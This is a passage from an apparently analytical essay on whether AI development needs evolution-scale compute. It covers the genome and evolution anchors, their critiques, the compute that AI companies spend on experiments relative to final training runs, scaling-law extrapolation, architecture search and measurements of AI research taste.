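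The genome's 750 megabytes can't all be devoted to the brain, because much of the genome has no known function and many genes act mainly in other organs. The adult brain stores far more than 750 megabytes. Byrnes's range for the cortex, 10 to 100 gigabytes, is low compared with other estimates, but it is still 13 to 130 times the size of the genome. *Lost in translation*, a paper on how far people's brains can share a common design, allows just one bit for each of 10¹⁴ synapses, which is still about 17,000 times what the genome could hold.

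Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* that the genome of the roundworm *C. elegans* is large enough to list every connection between its neurons. The genome holds about 2 × 10⁸ bits, and a complete table of which of the worm's 302 neurons connect to which would take only about 9 × 10⁴. The human genome is some 30 times as large as the worm's, but a list of the connections in the human cortex would need at least 10¹⁵ bits. So the human genome must hold rules for growing a brain instead of a plan of the finished wiring. Even a short rule, such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours", can specify a grid of any size.

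Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, called this mismatch the genomic bottleneck, and argued that the genome still encodes a great deal of behaviour. A colt can walk within hours of birth and a spider is born ready to hunt, before either could have learned much. Different species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still grow up to dig the kind their biological parents dug. Zador concludes that animals learn quickly mainly because they are born with highly structured brains, not because they have a clever learning algorithm.

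Some people conclude from the bottleneck that evolution can't have contributed much, since most of what an adult knows wouldn't fit in the genome. Others conclude that a small genome can still specify an excellent learner. Both can be true, because knowledge takes up far more room than the means of acquiring it. Programmers have written working training programs for language models in a few hundred lines, for example. A rat pup's brain begins to form a map the first time the pup explores outside its nest, so the ability to make maps must be inborn, but no genome could contain a map of the particular field where the pup lives.

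Neither conclusion settles how much searching evolution had to do, because a short answer can be very hard to find. The combination of a ten-digit lock is only 33 bits long, yet a thief may have to try ten billion combinations to find it. The size of the genome limits how much design evolution can have passed down, but we can infer almost nothing from it about how many animals had to live and die to produce that genome.

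### Growing a large network from a small one

Shuvaev and colleagues used two artificial networks to test how much ability can pass through such a bottleneck. The large network does a task. The small one stands in for the genome, taking the labels of any two neurons in the large network and outputting the strength of the connection between them. The researchers trained the large network briefly, adjusted the small one to reproduce the resulting connections, and rebuilt the large network from the small one's output. They then repeated the cycle with the rebuilt network, running 500 cycles for a network that reads handwritten digits.

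The digit reader had 636,010 parameters, and a "genome" of 1,973 parameters was enough to specify it. Before any further training, the rebuilt network got 94% of digits right, compared with 98% for a fully trained one and 10% for guessing. With a genome of 613 parameters, it got 79%. On the video game BeamRider, the team could compress the network about 3,500-fold and still get nearly its full trained performance without further training.

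When the team trained networks to recognise small colour photographs, the compressed ones started with better performance than ordinary ones, then improved along the same curve. Compression sped up learning only when the task changed. When the team reused the first two layers of the photograph network in a network that reads house numbers, the new network learned faster if the team had compressed those layers than if it had copied them directly.

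The networks that Midler and Vazquez evolved showed the opposite pattern. They started out no better than unevolved ones but learned about ten times as fast. This is probably because Midler and Vazquez selected for performance after training, while Shuvaev and colleagues optimised performance before it. An outer loop can apparently produce either inborn skill or a better learner, depending on what it selects for. The better learner matters more to developers of TAI, since once one machine has a skill, they can copy it to others.

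Shuvaev and colleagues' work doesn't show that a bottleneck reduces the computation needed for the search. They trained the whole large network by gradient descent before compressing it, so they saved no computation. Their artificial genome also absorbed what the large network had learned, which real genomes can't do. They compressed the network by about three orders of magnitude, but they estimate that the human cortex needs five or six.

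A newer experiment avoids the first of these problems. In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026) trained the small network directly, by passing the large network's errors back into it. The large network's task was to take in a stream of ones and zeros and output whether the sum of the last *n* digits was odd or even, for every *n* up to 40. It consisted of repeated modules, and the small network generated the connections between them. With 80 neurons per module, training the connections themselves would mean adjusting about 240,000 of them. That number grows as the task gets harder, while the small network hardly had to grow.

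Hamidi and colleagues, though, measure efficiency as task difficulty divided by the number of trained parameters, not by computation. The small network still has to generate every connection in the large one, which then has to run, and both steps take computation. Their result shows that gradient descent can find a compact description of a large working network, at least for simple memory tasks. The genome anchor depends on whether it can do the same for anything like a brain.

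### The genome anchor

Cotra used the size of the genome to estimate training compute. She assumed that a transformative model has as many parameters as the genome has bytes, about 7.5 × 10⁸, but runs at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, ten times her figure for the brain. She reasoned that evolution searched through compact genomes rather than every possible wiring of a large brain, and that developers might do the same.

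The training has to produce an ability that evolution selected for over many years, such as learning new skills quickly, so Cotra used horizon lengths of 1 to 32 years, averaging about five. At 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, a trial with five years of experience takes about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Her median estimate for the whole run is 3 × 10³³ FLOP, enough for about two billion such trials, or two to three per parameter. This total is three billion times the computation of one human lifetime.

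She gave this hypothesis a 10% weight. Taken literally, it requires researchers to design a network that works like a genome, and she was quite sceptical that they could. An ordinary network does between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter each time it runs, whereas this one would do millions. To build it, researchers would have to learn how DNA directs the growth of a brain, or invent something equally good without that knowledge. If this were easy, they would probably have done it already, because it would have saved so much computation. There was also little evidence that gradient descent could search the space of such networks efficiently.

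She found a looser version more plausible, in which the model is an ordinary large network and the size of the genome indicates only how many of its training examples have to last for years. The rest could be short and require little compute.

Her best evidence against both versions comes from mice, whose genome is about the same size as a human's. Suppose that a model running at 10¹¹ FLOP/s is big enough to pick up a new video game as well as a person does, and that it needs one hour-long trial per parameter. Training it would take

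10¹¹ FLOP/s × 3,600 s × 7.5 × 10⁸ ≈ 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP,

which cost a little over $2 million in 2020. Researchers had tried various ways of training models to learn like this, and none had worked. The evidence has weakened since, because language models do learn from examples in their context. But GPT-3 has more than 200 times as many parameters as the genome anchor allows.

### The evolution anchor

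Cotra based her highest estimate, the evolution anchor, on how much computation produced the genome, not on the genome's size. She calculated it by multiplying three numbers.

1. The first animals with neurons lived about 600 million years ago. She rounds the time since then to 10¹⁶ seconds.
2. About 10²¹ animals were alive at any moment. This is the present number of nematodes, the group of mostly tiny worms to which *C. elegans* belongs.
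3. Each performed about 10⁴ FLOP/s, a little more than one FLOP per second for each of the 7,500 or so synapses in *C. elegans*.

So the total is

10¹⁶ s × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP/s = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

She uses worms because small animals are so numerous that their nervous systems do about as much computation in total as those of large ones. Seven billion people at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each perform 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s, close to the nematodes' 10²⁵. But people appeared recently, while the number of tiny worms has probably been about the same all along.

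A total of 10⁴¹ FLOP is as much computation as 10¹⁷ human lifetimes. All the AI chips in the world in January 2026, running at their rated speed, would take about 200 billion years to do it.

The three inputs are not equally reliable:

| Input | Value used | How far it could be off |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 10¹⁶ s | 600 million years is nearer 2 × 10¹⁶ s |
| Animals alive at once | 10²¹ | Estimates for nematodes today run from 10²⁰ to 10²² |
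| FLOP/s per animal | 10⁴ | From about 10³ to 3 × 10⁸ |

The estimate of computation per animal is the weakest. The low figure in the table assumes one spike every ten seconds and one FLOP per spike. The high one uses the detailed Hodgkin–Huxley equations for each of a worm's 302 neurons, and would raise the total to 3 × 10⁴⁵ FLOP. The population figure is more uncertain than its range suggests, because there is no count of the worms alive 500 million years ago. Most animals also belonged to lines that contributed nothing to the human genome. They may have mattered as competitors, prey or parasites, but it's not obvious that a search for intelligence would have to simulate all of them.

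Shulman and Bostrom counted differently and got a far wider range. They started with 10¹⁹ insects, gave each the 10⁵ neurons of a fruit fly, and multiplied by ten to cover all other animals, which makes 10²⁵ neurons. Simulating a billion years of these neurons' activity in one year would take 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s, depending on the detail of the neuron model, or 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP in total. The bottom of the range looks too low, because their own inputs give 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP with their simplest model, which uses about 1 FLOP/s per neuron. Cotra's figure is therefore near the low end of what a simulation of every neuron would take.

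### Does the world need simulating too?

Neurons respond to what an animal senses, so a simulated animal needs a simulated environment. The forecaster Nuño Sempere objected that the evolution anchor leaves out the computation needed to simulate this environment. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt (2023) reviewed this and other criticisms and tried to quantify them.

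Two examples come from Sempere. The hardware recommended for the game Minecraft does about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, and a supercomputer that simulated the Earth's atmosphere did about 4 × 10¹³. Running the supercomputer for a billion years would add about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which is negligible compared with 10⁴¹.

That covers only one world, however, and 10²¹ worms have to share it. If each worm needed surroundings as detailed as a Minecraft player's, the environment would take 5 × 10³² FLOP/s and the whole run about 5 × 10⁴⁸ FLOP, nearly eight orders of magnitude above the anchor. But the compute needed might depend on the world's area instead of the number of worms. The Earth's surface is about 5 × 10¹⁴ square metres, so using 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for every square metre would only double the total. That is one RTX 4090 graphics card for each 4,000 square metres, enough to run quite a good video game. Sempere's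 objection is sound, but how much compute it adds depends on how rich a world has to be for intelligence to evolve in it. Ahuja and Schmidt tried to work that out and made little progress.

One critic, a blogger whom Ahuja and Schmidt discuss, argued that an upper bound should include every molecule because evolution acts on DNA. Ten billion people with 10²⁸ atoms each, multiplied by a million to cover other life and the environment, gives 10⁴⁴ atoms. At one FLOP per atom per second for 10¹⁶ seconds, simulating them would take 10⁶⁰ FLOP. The factor of a million is arbitrary, and a real molecular simulation takes far more than one FLOP per atom. There also seems to be little reason to simulate atoms when the goal is to find intelligence.

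Ege Erdil estimates evolution's computation from the energy the Earth receives from the Sun, not by counting animals. He uses Landauer's principle to work out how many bits that energy could erase. He then lowers the figure because each FLOP takes many erasures, real systems use far more energy per erasure than Landauer's minimum, and most sunlight has nothing to do with evolution. This leaves about 10³⁶ FLOP a year, or 10⁴⁵ over a billion years.

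Ahuja and Schmidt replaced Landauer's minimum with the energy that people use per FLOP, assuming that a human is at least as efficient as the average patch of sunlit Earth. This gave upper bounds of 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP based on the brain's energy use and 2 × 10⁴⁰ based on the whole body's. Both are close to Cotra's 10⁴¹, but the agreement offers limited reassurance because the conversion uses the same disputed estimates of the brain's FLOP/s. Ahuja and Schmidt also suspect that the conversion might be fundamentally flawed. An energy budget also can't cap the compute a simulation needs, because imitating a process can take more energy than the process itself, as with the supercomputer and the hurricane.

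### Was evolution lucky?

All these totals describe one planet on which intelligence evolved, and observers would find that it had evolved on their own planet no matter how unlikely that was. Shulman and Bostrom imagine an extreme case in which only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life produces intelligent beings. Rerunning Earth's history would then almost certainly produce none, however little compute a single run took.

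Probability theorists have not settled how much a person can infer from their own existence. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You wake up in room 7. Under one rule, the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random pick from the people who exist. A random pick is 100 times as likely to be in room 7 if there are ten rooms rather than a thousand, so the coin probably landed heads. Under another rule, the self-indication assumption, you also treat your existence as evidence that many people exist. This favours tails by a factor of 100, which cancels the evidence from the room number and leaves the odds even.

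The self-indication assumption favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, because a universe where it does contains vastly more observers. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that the assumption would outweigh even trillion-trillion-to-one evidence that intelligence is hard to evolve. They recognise that many people will dislike a rule that draws such strong conclusions about biology from almost nothing. Under the self-sampling assumption alone, our existence is no evidence either way, and the case has to rest on facts that an intelligent species would not necessarily observe.

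Cleverness evolved several times. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses use tools and have good memories. Crows do too, and one named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Humans could have evolved even if octopuses and crows hadn't become clever, so these animals' abilities suggest that getting from a very simple nervous system to a fairly capable brain doesn't take extraordinary luck. Evolving the first nervous system may still have taken such luck, as may the last stretch from a crow's abilities to a human's.

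The timing of evolution helps us assess the last stretch. An analogy is a burglar who has one hour to open a series of locks by trial and error, when some of the locks would normally take much longer than that. If we look only at burglaries that succeed, the hard locks all take about the same time on average, however hard they are, and about the same amount of time is left at the end. The more hard locks there are, the less time remains.

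Roughly one billion of the Earth's five and a half billion habitable years remain, which suggests that there were only a few hard steps. The economist Robin Hanson calculated that if there were seven, only 21% of the planets that produced intelligence would have done so as early as ours. His model also makes it very unlikely that more than one hard step happened in the six million years since the human and chimpanzee lineages split.

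According to Ahuja and Schmidt, Erdil used Hanson's later work to estimate that luck could add up to six orders of magnitude to the evolution anchor. He also argued that luck might add nothing, if the abilities that matter for general intelligence all arose in the last ten million years. The estimate depends heavily on Hanson's model, but six orders of magnitude is a far smaller correction than the 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets in Shulman and Bostrom's extreme case.

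Developers can also skip early steps that evolution may have needed luck to complete. *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence* (Hannun, 2021) compares two of them. Multicellular life evolved independently at least 25 times, so that step was probably not hard, but the merger of two simple cells that gave rise to all complex cells may have been a fluke. A programmer who wants to evolve intelligence doesn't have to wait for either, and Hannun suggests starting with the equivalent of the first large multicellular organisms. Developers who use neural networks start at a later stage, with neurons already in place. If the first neuron was evolution's luckiest step, they don't need to repeat it, unless artificial neurons lack something important that real ones have.

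### Why developers may need far less

Evolution was not optimized to save computation. As Cotra points out, the size of a wild population depends on how many animals the habitat can support, which was probably far more than an efficient search would use. Survival is also a noisy test of ability, since a clever animal can drown in a flood before it reproduces. Developers can instead test for exactly the abilities they want.

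Evolution also wasn't selecting only for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom note that much of natural selection went into other things, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites. Selection often worked against larger brains, which use more energy and take longer to mature, and where most animals die young, the ability to learn has little time to be useful. The same lethal mutations also keep recurring. An engineer could avoid all this waste, but Shulman and Bostrom can't say whether that would reduce the compute needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, so the argument can't support a forecast by itself. Starting from their highest compute estimate, a reduction of 5 orders of magnitude leaves 3 × 10⁴⁶ FLOP, and a reduction of 25 leaves 3 × 10²⁶, less than xAI used to train Grok 4.

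The record of actual AI systems is more informative. If evolution used 10²⁵ FLOP per second, training AlphaStar took as much computation as a hundredth of a second of evolution. Cotra remarks that if developers were only as efficient as evolution, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the first animals with neurons, which were probably something like tiny jellyfish. Training GPT-4 took as much computation as about two seconds of evolution, and training GPT-6 Astra took as much as less than two minutes.

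These comparisons give developers somewhat too much credit. GPT-4 learned from text written by people, whose brains evolution had already produced, and the engineers who designed it had such brains too. The relatively small amount of compute it took therefore doesn't prove that a search from scratch would take little compute. It does show that developers don't have to repeat that search, which is what matters for a forecast.

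Hannun draws the opposite conclusion from the same imbalance. Evolution took about a billion times as long as a child takes to become intelligent, so Hannun thinks AI researchers probably devote too little effort to artificial evolution, even if evolution's computation was much less efficient. That may be good advice about where to look for new ideas, but it doesn't follow that finding them would take as much computation as evolution used. Flight evolved four separate times, as Hannun notes, yet engineers did better by designing aeroplanes, which was also Byrnes's point about the Wright brothers. Intelligence may be harder to design directly than a wing, as Hannun argues, but AI has already made substantial progress with two minutes' worth of evolution's computation.

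### An estimate or an upper bound?

10⁴¹ FLOP is a poor estimate of what developers will need. Cotra gave the evolution anchor only a 10% weight, and she didn't carefully balance the arguments when she set its distribution. She thought there were fairly straightforward ways to improve on evolution, which should have moved the distribution down. But she left it centred on 10⁴¹, partly to make up for things she hadn't counted, such as whatever came before true neurons, and called this an easy fudge. The figure is even less plausible now that models trained with about 10²⁷ FLOP can do a day of skilled work.

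The estimate is not a strict upper bound on evolution's own computation either. A more detailed model of a worm's neurons adds more than four orders of magnitude, a rich environment might add seven or eight, and luck could add perhaps six.

The evolution estimate works much better as a loose upper bound on the computation developers need. The corrections that raise the total mostly account for replaying evolution faithfully, and a developer with 10⁴¹ FLOP would not need to simulate the evolution of worms. That much computation is enough for 10¹⁴ training runs the size of GPT-6 Astra's, or for fewer, far larger ones. Cotra put the chance that this much or less would be enough for transformative AI with 2020 algorithms at about 90%, and said that 75% would also be defensible. The 90% figure seems reasonable, and it should be higher with 2026 algorithms. The remaining doubt is mostly that current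 methods may lack something that no amount of computation can make up for.

But a bound 14 orders of magnitude above the largest known training run is weak evidence that TAI is far off, because it is compatible with TAI arriving next year or next century. Someone who expects evolution's search to delay AI has to show that particular parts of that search are necessary and would take a lot of compute to replace.

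## How much trial and error do AI developers pay for?

AI companies use part of their research computing for experiments with designs, data and settings, and part for final training runs, which produce the models they release. The experiment-to-run ratio is

compute for search and experiments ÷ compute for the final training run.

In Roodman's two-level model, k is one plus this ratio, so a ratio of 9 means the search adds one order of magnitude to the compute used in the final run. If a developer trained a model with one lifetime's compute after a search as large as evolution's, the ratio would be about 10¹⁷, and the search would add about 17 orders of magnitude.

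### What companies spend

OpenAI's spending in 2024 is the best-documented case. Epoch AI estimated it from press reports about documents that OpenAI had shown to investors. OpenAI reportedly spent $3 billion on training compute and $1 billion on research compute, but the $1 billion was one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which brings research compute to $2 billion and total research and development (R&D) spending to $5 billion.

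The cost of the final runs is an outside estimate. The largest, GPT-4.5's, probably used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, the middle of those ranges gives about $390 million. Other models, including GPT-4o and the video generator Sora Turbo, bring the total to roughly $500 million. So OpenAI spent about nine dollars on other R&D compute for every dollar it spent on final training runs.

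Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, made the same comparison for MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in January 2026. They estimated the FLOP in each company's final runs and converted it to dollars:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

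Nvidia's H800 chip peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. If a program achieves a quarter of that speed in practice and the chip costs $2 an hour, a dollar buys about 4.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. At that price, OpenAI's $5 billion would have bought about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 2,000 human lifetimes' worth.

| Company | Period | R&D compute | Share for final runs | Experiment-to-run ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 9 |
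| MiniMax | Late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 3 |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 7 |

MiniMax's low ratio depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share for final runs falls to 12.2% and the ratio rises to 7.

All three ratios probably overstate the amount of trial and error. They count everything except the final training runs of released models, so they include the cost of generating synthetic training data and of training finished models that the companies didn't release. Chips also sit idle more often during experiments, while researchers fix bugs or wait between jobs, so a dollar spent on experiments buys fewer FLOP than a dollar spent on a final run.

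OpenAI's ratio has probably risen since. Epoch AI projected that OpenAI would spend $9 billion on R&D compute in 2025, yet GPT-5's final run was smaller than GPT-4.5's. Still, a ratio of 100 is hard to reconcile with what companies spend. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on compute for training, research and internal use, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The filing doesn't separate experiments from final runs, but at a ratio of 100, only about $60 million would have gone to final runs. At the H800 price, that would buy little more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-4.

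One weakness of this evidence is that companies choose the ratio based on what they can afford and what they expect to pay off, and no company could have afforded an evolution-sized search even if it needed one. The spending figures are strong evidence that progress at the recent pace doesn't require such a search, but much weaker evidence about whether TAI needs some idea that nobody will find at current spending levels.

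### How small runs replace large ones

Companies can keep the ratio this low because they rarely try out a design at full size. They train small versions and extrapolate, using what researchers call scaling laws. When developers train the same kind of network with more and more compute, its loss usually falls along a smooth curve, roughly

loss = floor + a × C⁻ᵇ

where C is the training compute, the floor is the loss that no amount of compute would remove, and a and b depend on the design.

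Suppose a company wants to choose between designs A and B for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. It trains each with 10²⁰, 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP. Design A's loss above the floor is 1.00, then 0.89, then 0.79. Design B's is 1.05, then 0.91, then 0.79. B never does better than A in these tests, but each tenfold increase in compute reduces its loss above the floor by 13%, compared with 11% for A. If both trends continue, A will reach 0.50 at 10²⁶ FLOP and B will reach 0.46, so the company should choose B. The six small runs together use 2.2 × 10²² FLOP, about 1/4,500 of the compute for one full-size run.

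The trends might not continue. If B's true rate of improvement were also 11%, A would win. Companies therefore run larger tests as well, and Epoch AI cites the need to check whether algorithms scale as one reason experiments take so much compute. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher quoted in Transformer, calls such experiments essential before a long pre-training run, because a company wants to know that it has the right algorithm before it commits to the run.

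Hyperparameters are harder to extrapolate than designs, since the best values often change with the size of the network. Each neuron sums the signals from n neurons in the previous layer. The weights are random at the start of training, so many of the signals cancel and the sum grows only as √n. Training then changes the weights in a coordinated way, and the effects of those changes add up in proportion to n. A learning rate that suits a narrow network can therefore make a wide one unstable.

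Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, adjusted the starting weights and learning rate of each layer to the network's width, so that each training step changes every layer by about the same amount, whatever the width. In a simple three-layer network of width n with a master learning rate η, the learning rate is η × n for the first layer, η for the middle one and η ÷ n for the last, which also starts with smaller weights than usual. When they trained such networks to recognise images without this adjustment, the best learning rate shifted about tenfold as the width grew from 256 to 8,192. With the adjustment, the best η for a width of 128 was also the best for 8,192.

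They then tried this on a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters. They tuned the hyperparameters on a 40-million-parameter model, copied them to the large model and trained it once. The large model beat the original's published results, and the tuning took only 7% as much compute as the training.

At six FLOP per parameter per token, training the large model on 300 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. The tuning budget is 7% of that, or 8.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. One trial of the small model on the same text would take 7.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so the budget would be enough for about 12 trials, or about 470 if each trial used a fortieth of the text. Running 470 trials of the large model on all the text would take 5.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 18 times as much compute as OpenAI used to train the largest GPT-3.

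The experiment-to-run ratio for this tuning is 0.07. The saving was smaller for BERT-large, an older language model with 350 million parameters. Tuning a 13-million-parameter version took about as much compute as training the full model once. But the same tuning also worked for the smaller BERT-base, because a family of models can share one set of values.

The method doesn't work for settings whose purpose is to stop a network from memorising its training data, and the evidence that it works across networks of different depths and training runs of different lengths is purely experimental. It also only tunes an existing learning algorithm.

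In *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, Byrnes believes that OpenAI trained the largest GPT-3 model only once, with hyperparameters extrapolated from smaller studies, and that this worked well enough. He had earlier guessed that a brain-like learner would need 10 to 100 full runs, but in this essay he lowers the figure to "as few as 1 or 2", along with many smaller studies. He adds that after a disappointing run, developers might be able to repair the partly trained model instead of starting again.

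A hundred full training runs would use up two of the 17 orders of magnitude, and two runs would use up less than a third of one. Byrnes's lower figure fits how companies now train language models. These companies can learn from small studies because a language model's loss falls smoothly with scale, but nobody knows whether the same would be true of a brain-like algorithm. If such an algorithm did nothing interesting until it was nearly full size, developers would need more full runs.

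### Automated architecture search

In the late 2010s some researchers tried to breed better networks. Real (2018), in *Using Evolutionary AutoML to Discover Neural Network Architectures*, describes two such projects at Google. The first, in 2017, began with a thousand identical networks that had no hidden layers. At each step the program picked two at random, deleted the less accurate one, and copied the other with a random change, such as an extra connection between layers or a new learning rate. The networks eventually recognised small photographs about as well as networks designed by experts.

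The experiment did use evolution, but its starting building blocks included inventions that had taken people years, such as convolutions, which detect the same pattern in every part of a picture. Real compares the process to building a house from high-quality bricks.

The second project, described in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018), gave the program more help. An expert had already set the network's overall plan, a stack of repeated modules, and the search only had to design two kinds of module. The program kept a population of 100 networks. It repeatedly drew 25 of them at random, made a slightly altered copy of the most accurate, trained the copy from scratch and deleted the oldest network in the population. A design that had scored well only by luck soon disappeared, because its descendants also had to score well after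 being trained from scratch.

The researchers compared evolution with reinforcement learning and random search on the same set of designs. In reinforcement learning, a second network proposes designs and learns from how well they do. They ran each method five times, and each run trained 20,000 small networks over about a week on 450 graphics chips. Evolution found good designs sooner than reinforcement learning, but their final designs were about equally accurate. Both methods beat random search, and the evolved networks took less computation to run than those from reinforcement learning.

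The best evolved design, AmoebaNet-A, was slightly more accurate than the best earlier design found by reinforcement learning, at a similar size. An enlarged version set a record on ImageNet, a standard test, by naming 83.9% of the photographs correctly.

The chips, Nvidia K40s, had a peak speed of about 4 × 10¹² FLOP/s each, so one week-long search took at most about 10²¹ FLOP, a thousandth of the computation in one human lifetime. But the search took far more compute than training the resulting model. Training an enlarged version of the winning design on the same small photographs took 600 passes through the data, compared with 25 in each trial, and about three times as much arithmetic per pass. One full training run therefore used as much compute as roughly 80 trials, and the whole search used as much as about 250 full training runs. This ratio of search compute to training compute is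 far higher than OpenAI's.

The search discovered very little for the computation it used. Each module has five steps, and each step combines two earlier results after applying one of eight operations to each. The choices for both kinds of module multiply to about 3 × 10²⁹ possible designs, so recording which one won takes about 98 bits, as much information as 12 characters of text. People designed everything else about the network, including the training method. Google's experiments therefore support Byrnes's view that search supplies the last few details of a design, and they show that even those details can take a lot of computation to find if the trials are blind.

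Researchers soon found ways to reduce the computation required, for example by stopping weak candidates early or predicting a network's accuracy without fully training it. Automated search kept producing efficient image networks. Google developed one of them into the EfficientNet family, which Carlsmith used in his estimate. But automated search never became the main way to design large language models. Their developers have mostly kept the transformer, which people designed, and improved it with their own small experiments.

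The idea returned in 2025 with Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which uses a language model to propose changes to a program. An automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions go back to the model for further changes. Because the model was trained on a great deal of code, its suggestions are much more likely to work than random edits. Google DeepMind reported that one result, a better way of dividing up a large multiplication, shortened the training of its Gemini models by 1%. But the method needs a quick automatic test, so it is better suited to speeding up a calculation than to finding a new way of learning, which might take months to try out.

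### Choosing experiments well

Choosing better experiments can save a great deal of compute. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how much by comparing AI models with human researchers on eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data for a language model. The model or human proposed the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent wrote and ran the programs for everyone so that differences in programming skill would not affect the comparison. Each attempt could use one H100 for up to 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and used the best expert attempt as the baseline.

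They scored each model by its compute multiplier. If the expert took 40 hours of computing to reach a result that the model reached in 20, the multiplier is 2. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. GPT-4, released in 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. So on these tasks, choosing experiments well rather than badly was worth about 85 times as much compute, or nearly two orders of magnitude.

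Some of the less efficient models' searches resembled the tuning in the search argument. OpenAI's o1, for example, often found one workable solution and then used the rest of its budget to try different hyperparameters. Since December 2025 the best models' multipliers have doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results, ignoring how much compute they used, has improved more steadily, doubling every 14.6 months.

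The models can also save compute by predicting the results of experiments instead of running them. Jaffe and Sherburn asked several models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from the main tests. A simple guess is that the next score will equal the last one, and random variation between runs limits how accurate any prediction can be. The best model's accuracy was already halfway between that of the simple guess and this limit.

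These figures probably make the models look somewhat better than they are. The tasks came with a fast, reliable score, which researchers at AI companies often lack. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the multipliers of the two models they tested fell by about half, though with so few tasks the drop could have been chance. The models were also poor at judging whether a result was just noise. In the best human attempts, people first measured how much results varied between repeated runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

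TasteVal's results on novelty bear more directly on the search argument. Another model classified 540 final submissions by originality. Most followed a known recipe or combined known parts, some changed one of the parts, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. About 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs didn't contain one either. The human experts' submissions also had no new components, so the result doesn't show that AI models can't invent anything. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for invention, or the tasks may not have called for it. In either case, the evidence that models make search more efficient covers only the search for good combinations of known ideas. If TAI depends on several new ideas, as some defenders of the search argument think, TasteVal doesn't measure how much compute it takes to find them.

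Other evidence suggests that AI is taking over much of the routine work of running experiments, but not yet all of research. Owen (2026) concludes from early results on a test called InnovationEval that AI cannot yet automate AI R&D (*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 35% of those that involved launching them. Soni reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026 (*Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*).

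This doesn't necessarily lower the experiment-to-run ratio. Agents can reduce the compute needed for a given discovery by choosing experiments well, but they can also encourage researchers to run more experiments by making them easier to set up. In a company survey, the median OpenAI researcher was willing to give up 30% of their team's compute to keep coding agents for three months, so labour is evidently still a large part of an experiment's cost.

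### What about the rest of the field?

A defender of the search argument can object that no single company's accounts cover the whole search. OpenAI inherited gradient descent and took the transformer from a Google paper. Thousands of groups had tried other ideas over several decades, and most failed. A fair count would include their trials.

The early decades add almost nothing to such a count. According to Moravec, AI researchers between 1960 and 1990 used machines that performed about a million instructions per second. One such machine running continuously for 30 years would perform about 10¹⁵ instructions. Ten thousand of them would perform 10¹⁹, a ten-thousandth of the computation DeepMind used to train AlphaStar.

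Nearly all the computation is recent. In January 2026, the world's AI chips could do about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP/s, or 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP in a year. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the amount of new capacity has grown by about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate, all the computation done before 2026 equals about one year at the January level, and 2026 adds about twice that. The total through 2026 is a little over 10³⁰ FLOP, assuming that every chip always ran at full speed.

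Much of that was not search. OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates, and all the leading developers together probably used less than half. They spent part of their share on serving customers, and chips rarely run at full speed. If a tenth of the total went into search, the field has used about 10²⁹ FLOP. Even the full 10³⁰ leaves most of the gap between a lifetime and evolution untouched:

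| What the count includes | FLOP | Orders of magnitude above one lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 10²⁴ | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra's final run | Nearly 10²⁷ | 3 |
| That run plus experiments, at OpenAI's 2024 ratio | 10²⁸ | 4 |
| All AI chips to the end of 2026, at full speed | 10³⁰ | 6 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 17 |

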